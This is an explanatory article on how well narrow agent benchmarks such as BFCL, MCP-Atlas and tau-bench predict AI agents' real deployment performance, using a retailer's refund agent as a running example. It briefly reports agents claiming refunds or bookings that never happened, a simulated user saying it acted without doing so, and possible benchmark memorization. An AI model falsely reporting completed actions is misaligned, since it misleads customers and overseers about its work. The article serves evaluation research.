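# Whether narrow agent benchmarks predict how AI agents perform in real deployments

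## What an agent benchmark measures and what it means to predict deployment

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an agent has completed each one. The result is usually a success rate, the share of tasks the agent completed. People often start from success rates when choosing an agent for real work, although most benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks in artificial environments.

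Suppose an online retailer wants an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes in, the agent finds the order, checks it against the returns policy and then pays, refuses or passes the case to an employee. The retailer is considering two models. Model A passed 84% of the tasks on a public customer-service benchmark and model B passed 78%, but A costs twice as much to run. The retailer wants to know whether A will also be better at refunds, how many refunds it will get right, and whether that is good enough to let it handle money. Public benchmarks are seldom designed for such a buyer. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that the field had conflated the needs of model developers with those of application developers, which made it hard to identify the best agent for a particular use.

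### The system under test

The model is only one part of what a benchmark tests. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, keeps its state and turns its output into actions. The model acts by writing function calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with stated arguments, such as "refund order 1182, amount 40". The tools are the functions themselves, and many developers connect them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools and data. The tools act on an environment, such as an order database and a customer. In a test, another language model usually simulates the customer. The evaluator is the program or model that determines whether the agent passed.

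*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, sketches an evaluator for a customer support agent. The evaluator checks the final state to confirm that the ticket was resolved and the refund processed. It also checks the trajectory, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund under a cap and finished within ten turns. A language model then judges whether the agent showed empathy. Checking the final state matters because an agent can say it has made a booking or issued a refund when the database has no record of it.

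The retailer may keep only one of these parts, the model. It will probably write its own scaffold, its tools will connect to its own order system, including any odd fields and outages, and its customers will be real rather than simulated. Changing the scaffold alone can change a score considerably. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small experiment with three models, 15 tasks and one simulated user, in which only the scaffold changed. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 40% to 67%, a difference of four tasks, though chance variation between runs could account for about two of them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) sensibly distinguishes between evaluating a model, which should be tested in several scaffolds, and evaluating a deployed system, which can include the scaffold. The retailer wants to evaluate a deployed system, but the public score comes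 from someone else's scaffold.

The benchmark's evaluator cannot be used on real customers' requests, because nobody has worked out beforehand what the database should look like at the end. The retailer therefore has to measure the success rate in deployment separately, by having staff audit a sample of cases or by falling back on complaints and reversed refunds, which measure something slightly different.

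### Construct validity and predictive validity

Developers usually present a benchmark score as a sign of an ability such as "tool use" or "reasoning", rather than just a result on particular tasks. Psychologists call qualities like these, which nobody can observe directly, constructs. Intelligence and personality are other examples. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The sample covers all kinds of language-model benchmarks, so these figures describe the field as a whole better than they describe agent benchmarks.

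Predictive validity is the degree to which test results predict an outcome outside the test, called the criterion. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) defines a criterion as something directly measurable. For the retailer, the criterion could be the share of refund requests that the agent settles correctly.

A test can have one of these kinds of validity without the other. It might measure tool use very well but forecast refunds badly, because the agent's mistakes with refunds come from the wording of the returns policy rather than the tools. It might also forecast refunds well while experts disagree about what it measures. Salaudeen and colleagues, following an older argument in educational testing, would let the retailer use such a test to forecast refunds. Construct validity becomes important when there are no deployment results to compare with the scores.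 The retailer can then predict refunds from a score only with evidence that the score reflects a skill the agent has and that refunds require that skill.

So nobody can certify a benchmark as valid once and for all. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same 84% score may be good evidence of how an agent will do on further tasks from the benchmark but poor evidence of how well it will handle refunds.

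Showing that a benchmark predicts performance in deployment requires results from outside the benchmark, and few researchers collect them. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, reviewed 84 papers on evaluating agents and found technical metrics in 83% of them and any measurement over time in 5%. Researchers often compare one benchmark with another instead. This is cheaper and often informative, but two benchmarks may agree only because they share the same artificial features. Studies with human participants come closer to deployment, though the participants know they are being studied.

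### Order, rate and minimum standard

The retailer's three questions require different predictions: how the agents rank, how often they succeed in use, and whether an agent meets a minimum standard. A benchmark can predict one of these well without predicting the others.

Suppose the retailer tries both agents on live requests and has employees check every case. Agent A, built on model A, settles 61% correctly and agent B settles 55%. The benchmark predicted the order and the six-point gap correctly but overstated both rates by 23 points. If the retailer required at least 70%, both agents would pass on the benchmark and fail in use. Live scores can also be closer together than benchmark scores. If the live results had been 61% and 60%, the order would still be right, but A would hardly be worth twice the price. *EvalBuilder* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can preserve the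 ordering of models while shifting or compressing all of their scores.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by imitating the original procedure for collecting images. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Image classifiers are much simpler than agents, and the comparison was between two tests rather than between a test and deployment. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found a similar pattern on eight agent benchmarks, where a subset of the tasks predicted the ranking of agents on the full benchmark more reliably than it predicted their scores.

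Some definitions of predictive validity consider only how agents rank. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging agent configurations by the correlation between their ranks inside and outside the sample of tasks. That would help the retailer choose between A and B, but not decide whether to use either.

A minimum standard must reflect the consequences of errors as well as their frequency. Many retailers would prefer an agent that fails on 15% of requests by passing simple cases to an employee over one that fails on 10% by paying people who are owed nothing. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that even a perfectly measured property can lead to an invalid conclusion if the standard does not fit the consequences of error, and that the same evidence can justify going ahead in one setting and stopping in another. They advise deciding how much risk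 is tolerable before looking at the evidence.

### Rank correlation

Studies that compare two orderings usually report a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that says how far the orderings agree. A value of 1 means identical order, −1 means exactly reversed order, and values near 0 mean no consistent relation. The most common version is Spearman's ρ (rho). With no ties, its formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

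where *n* is the number of agents and *dᵢ* is the difference between agent *i*'s ranks in the two orderings. Tied agents share the average of the ranks they occupy, and the calculation then uses the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

Suppose the retailer adds three more agents and tries each of the five on 200 live requests. All the figures are invented.

| Agent | Benchmark | In use | Benchmark rank | Rank in use | *d* | *d²* |
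|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 61% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 78% | 55% | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 71% | 57% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 66% | 43% | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 52% | 30% | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9. The formula uses only the ranks, not the success rates, so ρ can be 0.9 even when the error is more than 20 points for four of the five agents. Some authors prefer Kendall's τ (tau), which compares agents in pairs. Nine of the ten possible pairs are in the same order on both lists, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Ndzomga recommends τ because it is easy to interpret, since (τ + 1)/2 is the chance that a randomly chosen pair is in the right order, here 90%. That chance is a more natural measure than ρ for a buyer choosing between two agents.

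A ρ of 0.9 is less impressive when it comes from only five agents. Five agents can be ranked in 120 different orders, and five of those match the benchmark's order with a ρ of at least 0.9, so a benchmark unrelated to deployment performance would do this well about one time in 24. With three agents, it would reach a perfect 1.0 one time in six. Small samples also make ρ more sensitive to small differences in order. Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise matching ranking lowers ρ by 0.1 with five agents, but by less than 0.01 with twelve.

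Close scores also make ρ unstable. Agents B and C differ by four requests out of 200, well within the range of chance. If a second trial of the same agents put B just ahead of C, ρ would rise to 1.0. If instead A slipped to 56%, between C and B, ρ would fall to 0.7. The same problem appears in *RehearsalBench* (2026), which compares twelve models' benchmark scores with their scores on changes at real companies. One model ranked second on the benchmark and fifth on the real changes, where the models ranked fourth to eighth had almost the same score.

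More tasks help when scores are close. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work on tables of data, includes a proof that the expected disagreement between two independent benchmarks of equal size shrinks exponentially as both grow, at a rate that depends on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart. But adding tasks doesn't make up for having too few agents.

### From a score to a deployment

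Basing a decision on a benchmark score involves four steps of reasoning, and each can fail separately. The educational theorist Michael Kane set them out for tests of people, and *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer, describes them. First, the score must reflect the performance that took place, which for an agent means that the evaluator was right. Second, the combined scores must reflect performance in the test setting generally, meaning that the agent's result would hold on similar tasks. Third, performance in the test setting must reflect performance in real life, meaning that the tasks resemble the agent's work. Fourth, performance in real life must be a reasonable basis for the decision.

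Suppose agent A's 84% came from 100 tasks, and an employee who reads the trajectories finds that in six of the passes the agent refunded the wrong item, which the evaluator missed because it checked only the total. Correcting those six lowers the score to 78%. An evaluator can also fail an agent that did well. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task on which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better, but failed the test as written.

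The next step, generalizing to further tasks of the same kind, is partly a matter of statistics. Even with a perfect evaluator, 84 passes in 100 tasks are compatible with a long-run rate from about 77% to 91%, a range that includes B's 78%. Freiesleben and Zezulka list the conditions that make this generalization safe: the test data must be independent of the model, randomly sampled from a single population, and large enough. If the tasks were in the model's training data, the first condition is not met, and adding more tasks from the same source does not fix that.

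Predicting deployment performance also depends on how closely the benchmark resembles the work. Suppose every benchmark customer supplies an order number, but only 60% of the retailer's customers do. If agent A settles 78% of the complete requests and 35% of the incomplete ones, its overall rate is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 35%, or about 61%. An agent that is weaker on complete requests but better at asking for missing information could overtake a rival, as C overtook B. A narrower test, such as the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which scores the function calls that models write, resembles the work even less.

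Separate studies cannot always be combined to predict deployment performance from a benchmark score. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two findings can each be sound but still not support a combined conclusion, because what the first measures is not what the second assumes. The difference can be hard to notice if both studies use the term "customer service". Suppose the retailer runs a pilot in which an employee approves every refund before it goes out, and the pilot goes well. That is good evidence that the agent and the employee work well together on this retailer's requests. It does not show that the benchmark predicted the outcome, and nobody has yet tested the agent without the employee.

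## How function-calling benchmarks are built and scored

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) comes from a team at the University of California, Berkeley. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, call it the de facto standard for evaluating function calls. The first version tested single requests. According to Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the page for the team's software, version 2 added requests from companies and open-source users, and version 3 added conversations. Version 4, from July 2025, added web search, memory and a test of sensitivity to formatting. Other teams have since built benchmarks in which agents use working software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and a language model grades the results.

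### Checking a single call

A function schema tells the model what a function does and which arguments it takes. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a page from an open collection of AI tests, includes an example from the benchmark. The function is `calc_binomial_probability`, which works out how likely a given number of successes is in a series of trials. Its arguments are:

| Argument | Type | Required | Meaning |
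|---|---|---|---|
| `n` | integer | yes | number of trials |
| `k` | integer | yes | number of successes |
| `p` | float (a number that can have decimals) | yes | chance of success on each trial |

The user describes a game in which a die lands on six 60% of the time, and asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The expected call is:

`calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`

The user never mentions trials or successes and gives the chance as a percentage, so the model has to translate the request into the function's terms.

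For most single-turn tasks, BFCL's evaluator checks the call without running it. It turns the call into an abstract syntax tree, a structure that represents the parts of a piece of code and leaves out details such as spacing. It then compares the tree with the schema and an answer key. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) and EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, the documentation of a toolkit for running the benchmark, both describe this check. Applied to the die example, it goes as follows:

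1. The function name must match. Some models cannot use dots in function names, so EvalScope has a setting that converts dots to underscores. Without it, such a model could fail for a reason that has nothing to do with the request.
2. The call must include `n`, `k` and `p`, and no arguments that the schema lacks.
3. Each argument must have the right type. Writing `n="20"` would supply text instead of an integer. Lists must also have their items in the right order.
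4. Each value must be one that the answer key accepts. `p=60` fails. For a text argument, the key may accept several forms, such as "New York" and "New York City".

A call that fails at any step scores zero, however close it was.

The die example comes from a part of BFCL in which the evaluator runs the function and compares the result. This method can disagree with a syntax-tree check. A model might count the rolls that are not sixes and write `k=15, p=0.4`. This gives the same probability, about 0.0013, so the user would get the right answer, but a syntax-tree check that accepted only 5 and 0.6 would fail the call. However, running functions requires keeping every one of them working. Patil and colleagues chose to check the structure of calls because that method extends easily to thousands of functions.

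### Several calls, or none

BFCL's single-turn tasks vary in how many functions the model can choose from and how many calls it must make. In "multiple" tasks, the model must pick the right function from several. In "parallel" tasks, it must write several calls at once, for example to get the weather in three cities. "Parallel multiple" tasks require both. One wrong call fails the whole task, so a model that gets each call right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 86% of three-call tasks. A lower score on parallel tasks therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is less accurate on each call.

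The team calls the original, expert-written tasks "non-live" and the tasks from users "live". The live tasks resemble real use more closely, but a live score still doesn't measure performance in deployment, because the evaluator compares the model's calls with an answer key and doesn't check whether a user got what they needed.

Irrelevance tests offer the model only functions that cannot help with the request, and the model passes if it makes no call. For example, if a customer asks the retailer's agent about job vacancies and its only function issues refunds, the agent should not call it. A model that never called any function would score 100% on these tests, so the score means little without the model's accuracy on requests that do need a call.

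*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that scores on function calls and irrelevance tests can move in opposite directions when developers fine-tune a small model (train it further on chosen examples). One fine-tuned version lost 57 points of accuracy on non-live calls but gained 7 points on non-live irrelevance tests. Another raised the multi-turn score from 21.9% to 26.6% but lowered the non-live irrelevance score from 88.8% to 75.0%. A retailer whose agent handles money might reasonably prefer the original model.

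### Conversations and simulated systems

In the multi-turn tasks, the model works on a simulated system, such as a set of files, and responds to a series of user requests that the benchmark's designers wrote in advance. Comparing every call with an answer key would be too strict here, because models can reach the same result with different calls.

Suppose the user asks for a new folder called "2026" with a report moved into it. One model lists the existing files first, while another creates the folder straight away. According to EvalScope, the evaluator compares the state of the simulator, here the folders and files, with the expected state at the end of each turn. Both models pass if the report ends up in the right place. A model that also deleted another file would fail because the states would differ.

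Looking something up does not change the simulator's state, so if the user asks for a share price, the state is the same whether the model checked the price or invented it. The evaluator therefore checks that the trajectory contains the minimum series of calls the task requires, and allows extra calls. It fails any turn that exceeds 20 steps.

Some multi-turn tasks withhold a function the model needs. Others leave out a detail, such as which file to move, that the model should ask for instead of guessing. A third set adds a lot of surrounding text. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can score close to the maximum on non-live single calls and still fail in the multi-turn categories.

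### Web search, memory and the overall score

In version 4's web-search tasks, the model writes search queries, reads the results and writes an answer. Half of the score comes from runs without snippets, the short extracts that search engines show under each link, so the model must choose which pages to open without them. *AgenticQwen* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 57% with snippets and 36% without.

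In the memory tasks, a preliminary run fills the model's memory before the questions begin. The tasks use three kinds of memory. Qwen3-235B scored 14.2% with a store of labelled entries, 15.5% with a store that it searched by similarity of meaning, and 47.1% with a summary that it kept rewriting. The kind of memory is part of the scaffold, and changing it roughly tripled the same model's score.

Version 4 also measures format sensitivity, or how much a model's results change when the same task appears in a different format. This doesn't count towards the overall score, which is

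$$\text{Overall} = 0.4A + 0.3M + 0.1L + 0.1N + 0.1H$$

where *A* is the agentic score, *M* multi-turn, *L* live, *N* non-live and *H* "hallucination", the name for the irrelevance tests in this formula. The weights appear in EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ImproveAnyTask*, use the same ones and explain that the agentic score is the plain average of web search and memory, which therefore count for 20% each.

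Single calls make up a small part of the total score. In EvalScope's sample run, which used ten questions per category, the model qwen-plus scored 85% on both live and non-live calls and 95% on irrelevance, but about 36% on agentic tasks and 37.5% on multi-turn tasks. Its overall score was 52%.

Two models can also reach the same total in very different ways. The figures for these two are invented.

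| Part of the score | Weight | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| Multi-turn | 30% | 50 | 40 |
| Live | 10% | 80 | 70 |
| Non-live | 10% | 90 | 80 |
| Hallucination | 10% | 90 | 60 |
| Overall | | 57 | 57 |

Model F scores 16 + 15 + 8 + 9 + 9 = 57 overall, and model G scores 24 + 12 + 7 + 8 + 6 = 57. The agentic part matters little for a refund agent that never searches the web and keeps its records in the order system. If the retailer drops that part and rescales the rest, F scores 68 and G scores 55, a 13-point difference on the parts that resemble the job that doesn't appear in the overall scores.

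The weights reflect what the designers think matters and have little to do with the number of questions. Yao and colleagues left out web search, which requires a paid search service, and tested models on 3,890 of the remaining questions. Only 131 of these were memory questions, run once with each kind of memory, yet they made up a quarter of the adjusted score.

A model's summary score also depends on how skipped categories are treated. Gorilla's software counts any category the user has not run as zero, so a model tested without web search can score at most 80%. Yao and colleagues instead divide by the remaining weights, and warn that the result is not directly comparable with the official score. Suppose model F's 40% on agentic tasks is the average of 45% on web search and 35% on memory. Its official score is 57%. Without web search, it would score 48% under Gorilla's method and 60% under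 Yao and colleagues' method. All three figures could appear under the name "BFCL v4", so a buyer should check which parts the tester ran.

### Benchmarks built on MCP servers

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers tools to agents, such as map search or file editing. Benchmarks built on these servers test whether an agent can find the right tools and use what they return. A syntax-tree check of a single call cannot test this.

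*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 tasks, written and checked by human experts, that use 36 real servers with 220 tools. Each task is a single request that names no server or tool, and 98.6% of the tasks require tools from at least two servers. The agent sees about 15 tools on average and needs about four of them. The rest are distractors, often similar enough to be plausible choices.

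*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has fewer tasks but far more tools. Its 95 everyday tasks include summarizing the news and saving it as a PDF, and it offers 527 tools on 70 servers. The agent has to search for tools by describing what it needs, and the scaffold returns the five whose descriptions match best. The success rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 79% to 64% when the scaffold returned only one tool, and did not change when it returned ten.

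The search can fail even when the agent describes its need sensibly. Mo and colleagues give the example of a request to convert a YouTube video to MP3. A suitable tool existed, but its description mentioned extracting audio tracks, so the search could miss it. Such search failures made up nearly half of all failures in the trajectories they examined. The retailer's agent, with perhaps a dozen tools, would not need this search, so a low score on LiveMCPBench could reflect a difficulty it will never face.

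### How a language model grades an agent

Some questions on these benchmarks have answers that change daily, and many tasks have several good solutions. MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench therefore use an LLM judge, a language model given a grading prompt. The prompt contains a description of the task, the material to grade, the criteria, and a fixed format for the verdict so that a program can read it.

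*UniACE* (2026), a separate evaluation framework, includes a prompt for a model that judges answers to BFCL's memory questions. The judge receives a set of acceptable answers and the model's response, and returns 1 or 0 with a short explanation. It passes "I think it is Red" when the answer is "Red", but fails "5 or 6" when the answer is 5. A program that required an exact match would fail both responses, while one that searched for the right answer anywhere in the response would pass both.

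MCP-Atlas checks the agent's final answer against a list of claims, the separate facts that a correct answer should contain. A task has 4.7 claims on average. The judge gives each claim 1 if the answer fulfils it, 0.5 if it does so partly and 0 if it doesn't. The agent passes the task if the average of these scores is at least 0.75.

Suppose an agent has to find the museum nearest a hotel and report its name, opening hours, ticket price and distance. If only the price is wrong, it scores 3/4 = 0.75 and passes. If the distance is also only partly right, it scores 2.5/4 = 0.625 and fails. Allowing one mistake in four may suit a research task, but a refund message with the right customer, order and date and the wrong amount would also pass, and the retailer could lose money.

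Bandi and colleagues record a correct series of tool calls for each task, but use it only to check the task and diagnose failures. An agent passes or fails based entirely on its final answer, so it can pass using a different series of calls. It could also delete a file along the way and still pass. BFCL would catch the deletion because it compares simulator states.

The judge in LiveMCPBench reads the agent's trajectory along with the task, the tool descriptions and a list of key points, which are the conditions a successful agent must satisfy. It returns a single verdict of success or failure. For the news task, the key points might be finding today's news, summarizing it and saving the summary as a PDF. This judge can check whether the agent called the file-saving tool, but it has much more to read, since Claude Sonnet 4 took about 20 turns per task. It agreed with human graders only about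 four times in five on trajectories from Claude models.

Programs can check changing facts too. According to *ToolGate* (2026), the MCP-Universe benchmark has 231 tasks on 11 servers and uses 84 evaluators to check different aspects of the agents' work. Some of them look up the current answer, such as a share price, from a live source during grading. Grading this way doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but somebody has to write each program. Bandi and colleagues say such benchmarks stay below 250 tasks because of the effort of writing these programs and of writing tasks by hand.

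Their results suggest that a test of function calls alone would miss much of what goes wrong. They had an automated system assign a main cause to each of about 6,900 failures. It attributed 36.7% to errors in using tools, such as choosing the wrong one or writing a malformed call, and the rest to problems such as misunderstanding the task, stopping too early or combining the results wrongly. The balance varied between models. OpenAI's o3 Pro made no tool calls in 40% of the tasks it failed, although every task required outside information.

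### Top scores and who reported them

LLM Stats' *BFCL-V4* page, which gathers published results, lists eight models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has the highest score, 72.9%, and the average is 58.3%. All eight scores are self-reported, and LLM Stats has verified none. Developers who report their own scores choose which settings to use and whether to publish the results, though the scores can still be accurate.

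Developers can also train a model for a particular benchmark. Yao and colleagues built an automated system that does this within 24 hours. It raised a small base model's scores by an average of 17 points across 13 benchmarks, including their version of BFCL. They kept the final test questions away from the system, so the gains reflect more than memorized answers. They did not systematically measure how the training affected the model's other abilities, which the retailer would rely on if its requests differed from BFCL's.

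MCP-Atlas's developers at the data company Scale AI ran 20 models under the same conditions. Meta's Muse Spark came first with 82.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 79.1% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 78.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was also the main judge, so it graded its own answers as well as the other models'. Several of these companies have since released newer models.

The ranking of the top models is uncertain. Bandi and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two more of the models under test, judge every task. Claude Opus 4.7 came second, third or fifth depending on the judge. Each model's score varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points between judges, about as much as the gap between the first and third models. A retailer could not safely use these scores to choose between the top models, but it could rule out the weakest, which passed 40.2% of tasks.

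Scale AI published half of the tasks and kept the other half private. All but one of the models did better on the public half, by up to 9.6 points. The public tasks may just have been easier, which would raise every model's score, but that would not so readily explain why the average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 4.8 for Anthropic's. Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps as a reason to investigate further, not as evidence that any model had seen the tasks in training.

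Mo and colleagues tested 12 models on LiveMCPBench in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 78.95%, and most of the others scored between 30% and 50%. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

### What the designs leave out

Benchmark designers have good reason to keep tools fixed, because scores from different months would otherwise be hard to compare. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* that the interfaces of outside services change and new tools keep appearing. Mo and colleagues cite a finding that 55.6% of the services in ToolBench, an older benchmark, were no longer available. They packaged their own tools so that everyone tests with the same set, and Bandi and colleagues fixed the version of each server. Neither benchmark shows how an agent would perform if the retailer's refund function gained a new required argument.

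Permissions get even less attention. Mo and colleagues excluded servers that need an access key, which made the benchmark easier to run but removed many of the services that hold private accounts and company data. Bandi and colleagues restrict the files and network addresses that their servers can reach. These restrictions are sensible for a test, but they hide some of the damage an agent would do with wider access. An agent that may issue refunds of up to 50 dollars must also recognize that it may not issue one for 500, and neither an irrelevance test nor a list of claims measures whether it does.

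Function-calling benchmarks only partly test how agents handle slow or failing services. A syntax-tree check runs no services, so it can't test this at all. MCP-Atlas uses live services that impose rate limits and return temporary errors, though its developers restart the servers between runs. In LiveMCPBench, Mo and colleagues describe how a network timeout could lead an agent to abandon a task without retrying. Speed does not affect the pass rate on MCP-Atlas, but Bandi and colleagues report it separately. Muse Spark took about two minutes per task, and Claude Opus 4.7 took a little over one. Their scores differed by three points, which might matter less to a customer waiting in a chat window than the extra minute.

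Real customers also leave things out, change their minds and misremember their order numbers. BFCL covers some of this with tasks that leave out details. MCP-Atlas gives the agent one complete request and no chance to ask a question, and Bandi and colleagues list clarification over several turns as future work. According to *Agent-Reflex*, ACEBench includes requests that lack necessary details, and ToolSandbox has a simulated user and some tasks in which the agent has to ask a question before it can act. Customer-service benchmarks such as τ-bench are built around this kind of conversation between user and agent.

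## Customer-service benchmarks and their simulated customers

The best-known benchmark of this kind is τ-bench, from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents for other businesses. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's rules and update a database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes the first two domains, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Sierra has since added phone support, banking and voice calls. The retailer choosing between models A and B would probably look at the shop first, since several of its tasks are returns.

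### One retail task

In one of these tasks, the simulated user is a model with hidden instructions to play a customer named Mei Davis. Mei wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The instructions also give her a mood: "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief."

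The agent sees none of this. It has a policy document and 15 tools, seven of which can change the shop's database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei cannot have both. The software enforces some rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but the agent has to apply the others.

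A successful conversation could go like this:

1. Mei asks for the return and the exchange together. The agent asks who she is and looks up her order.
2. The agent finds in the policy that it can do only one of the two, and looks up the prices of the cheaper items.
3. It tells Mei that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
4. Mei chooses the return and confirms it. The agent calls `return_delivered_order_items` with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card.
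5. Mei has nothing else to ask, so the simulated user sends a marker that ends the conversation.

The agent then passes only if the final database is identical to the one that the correct return would produce and its replies contain "54.04" and "41.64". The rest of its wording and the number of lookups it makes don't affect the result.

This check misses some mistakes. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm would break the policy and still pass. The evaluator also searches only for the two numbers and doesn't check what the agent said about them.

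This way of scoring works only if each task has a single correct outcome. If Mei's instructions left open which card should get the refund, the simulated user might choose differently each time, and a good agent would sometimes fail. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each retail task more than 40 times, read the trajectories of those with low success rates and rewrote unclear instructions, though later audits still found faulty answer keys. With such instructions, the simulated customer has decided in advance what to do in every situation the policy allows, while many of the retailer's real customers will make up their minds during the chat.

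### Customers who act, company documents and phone calls

In the original benchmark, only the agent can change anything. τ²-bench, released in June 2025, adds a telecom domain about faulty mobile phones in which the customer can act too. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, explains that the customer has a separate set of tools and the agent must guide the customer through them. For instance, the agent cannot turn off airplane mode on the customer's phone and has to get the customer to do it.

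This also gives the simulated user new ways to make mistakes. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) quotes a simulated user that told the agent it was turning airplane mode off but never called the tool to do so. The phone stayed in airplane mode, and the agent passed the task anyway.

Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, from March 2026, added a banking domain in which the agent no longer works from a single policy document but has to search 698 company documents. Some of its tools appear only in those documents. To settle a disputed payment, it might have to find the right dispute policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. The average task requires information from 18.6 documents. At launch the best model, GPT-5.2, passed about 25% of the tasks. It passed only about 40% when Sierra gave it exactly the documents it needed, so finding them is only part of the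 difficulty.

The same release added voice calls. The simulated caller may have an accent, phone from a noisy café on a bad line and interrupt the agent. Text models that answer without a separate reasoning stage passed about 54% of tasks. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI passed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. An agent that misheard one letter of a name or email address could fail to verify the caller, and every later step then failed. Victor Barres, who works on the benchmark at Sierra, wrote in May 2026 that voice agents had closed most of the gap to text models without reasoning in about eight months.

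### Agents that build agents

In all of these tests, Sierra wrote the agent's policy and tools. A real company has to produce its own, and many now give that work to coding agents. *τ^τ-Bench* (pronounced "hyper-tau-bench"; Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether a coding agent can build a whole customer-service agent. The coding agent gets a simulated company's handbooks, chat transcripts, spreadsheets and recordings, and access to company software that may contain faults. In some tasks it can also question a simulated client, who knows requirements that are not in the records.

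The finished agent then serves simulated customers in τ-bench-style tasks that its builder never saw. Its score is its success rate minus a penalty for overspending. An agent that passed 60% of the tasks but cost 20% more per conversation than budgeted would score 40%.

The best builder, Claude Opus 5 working in Claude Code, scored 23.9% across 53 tasks, while reference agents written by experts scored 82.2%. Sierra's summary of the results, *Hyper-τ-bench*, attributes much of the difference to how little information the builders gathered. On banking tasks, they opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files. They asked the client at most four questions, even when only the client knew 20 to 25 of the requirements. On tasks where the reference agents scored 95% to 100%, the builders' agents scored 5% when the builders asked no questions and 25% when they asked two.

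The retailer might therefore pick the better model and still get a poor refund agent if nobody asks the returns team how it handles unusual cases. But hyper-tau doesn't measure real deployment either, because what Shi and colleagues call production traffic is also simulated.

### Current scores

Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an update on the banking domain, reports that the leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks. When Yao and colleagues first ran the benchmark, GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks.

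Some of the rise may come from memorization. In building hyper-tau, Shi and colleagues changed every policy value in the airline and retail domains because a model could have recalled the public values from its training. They left telecom and banking unchanged because they had seen far less memorization there.

Banking is still hard, although scores have doubled since March. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% in Sierra's tests. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a leaderboard based on the company's own tests, now ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The domain has about 100 tasks, so the gap between first and third is less than one task.

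A single score for each model also doesn't show how the simulated customer affects the result. Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and used seven models to simulate the customer.

| Domain | Tasks | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 114 | 83.3% | 96.5% |
| Airline | 50 | 64.0% | 92.0% |
| Retail | 114 | 58.8% | 88.6% |
| Banking | 97 | 41.2% | 45.8% |

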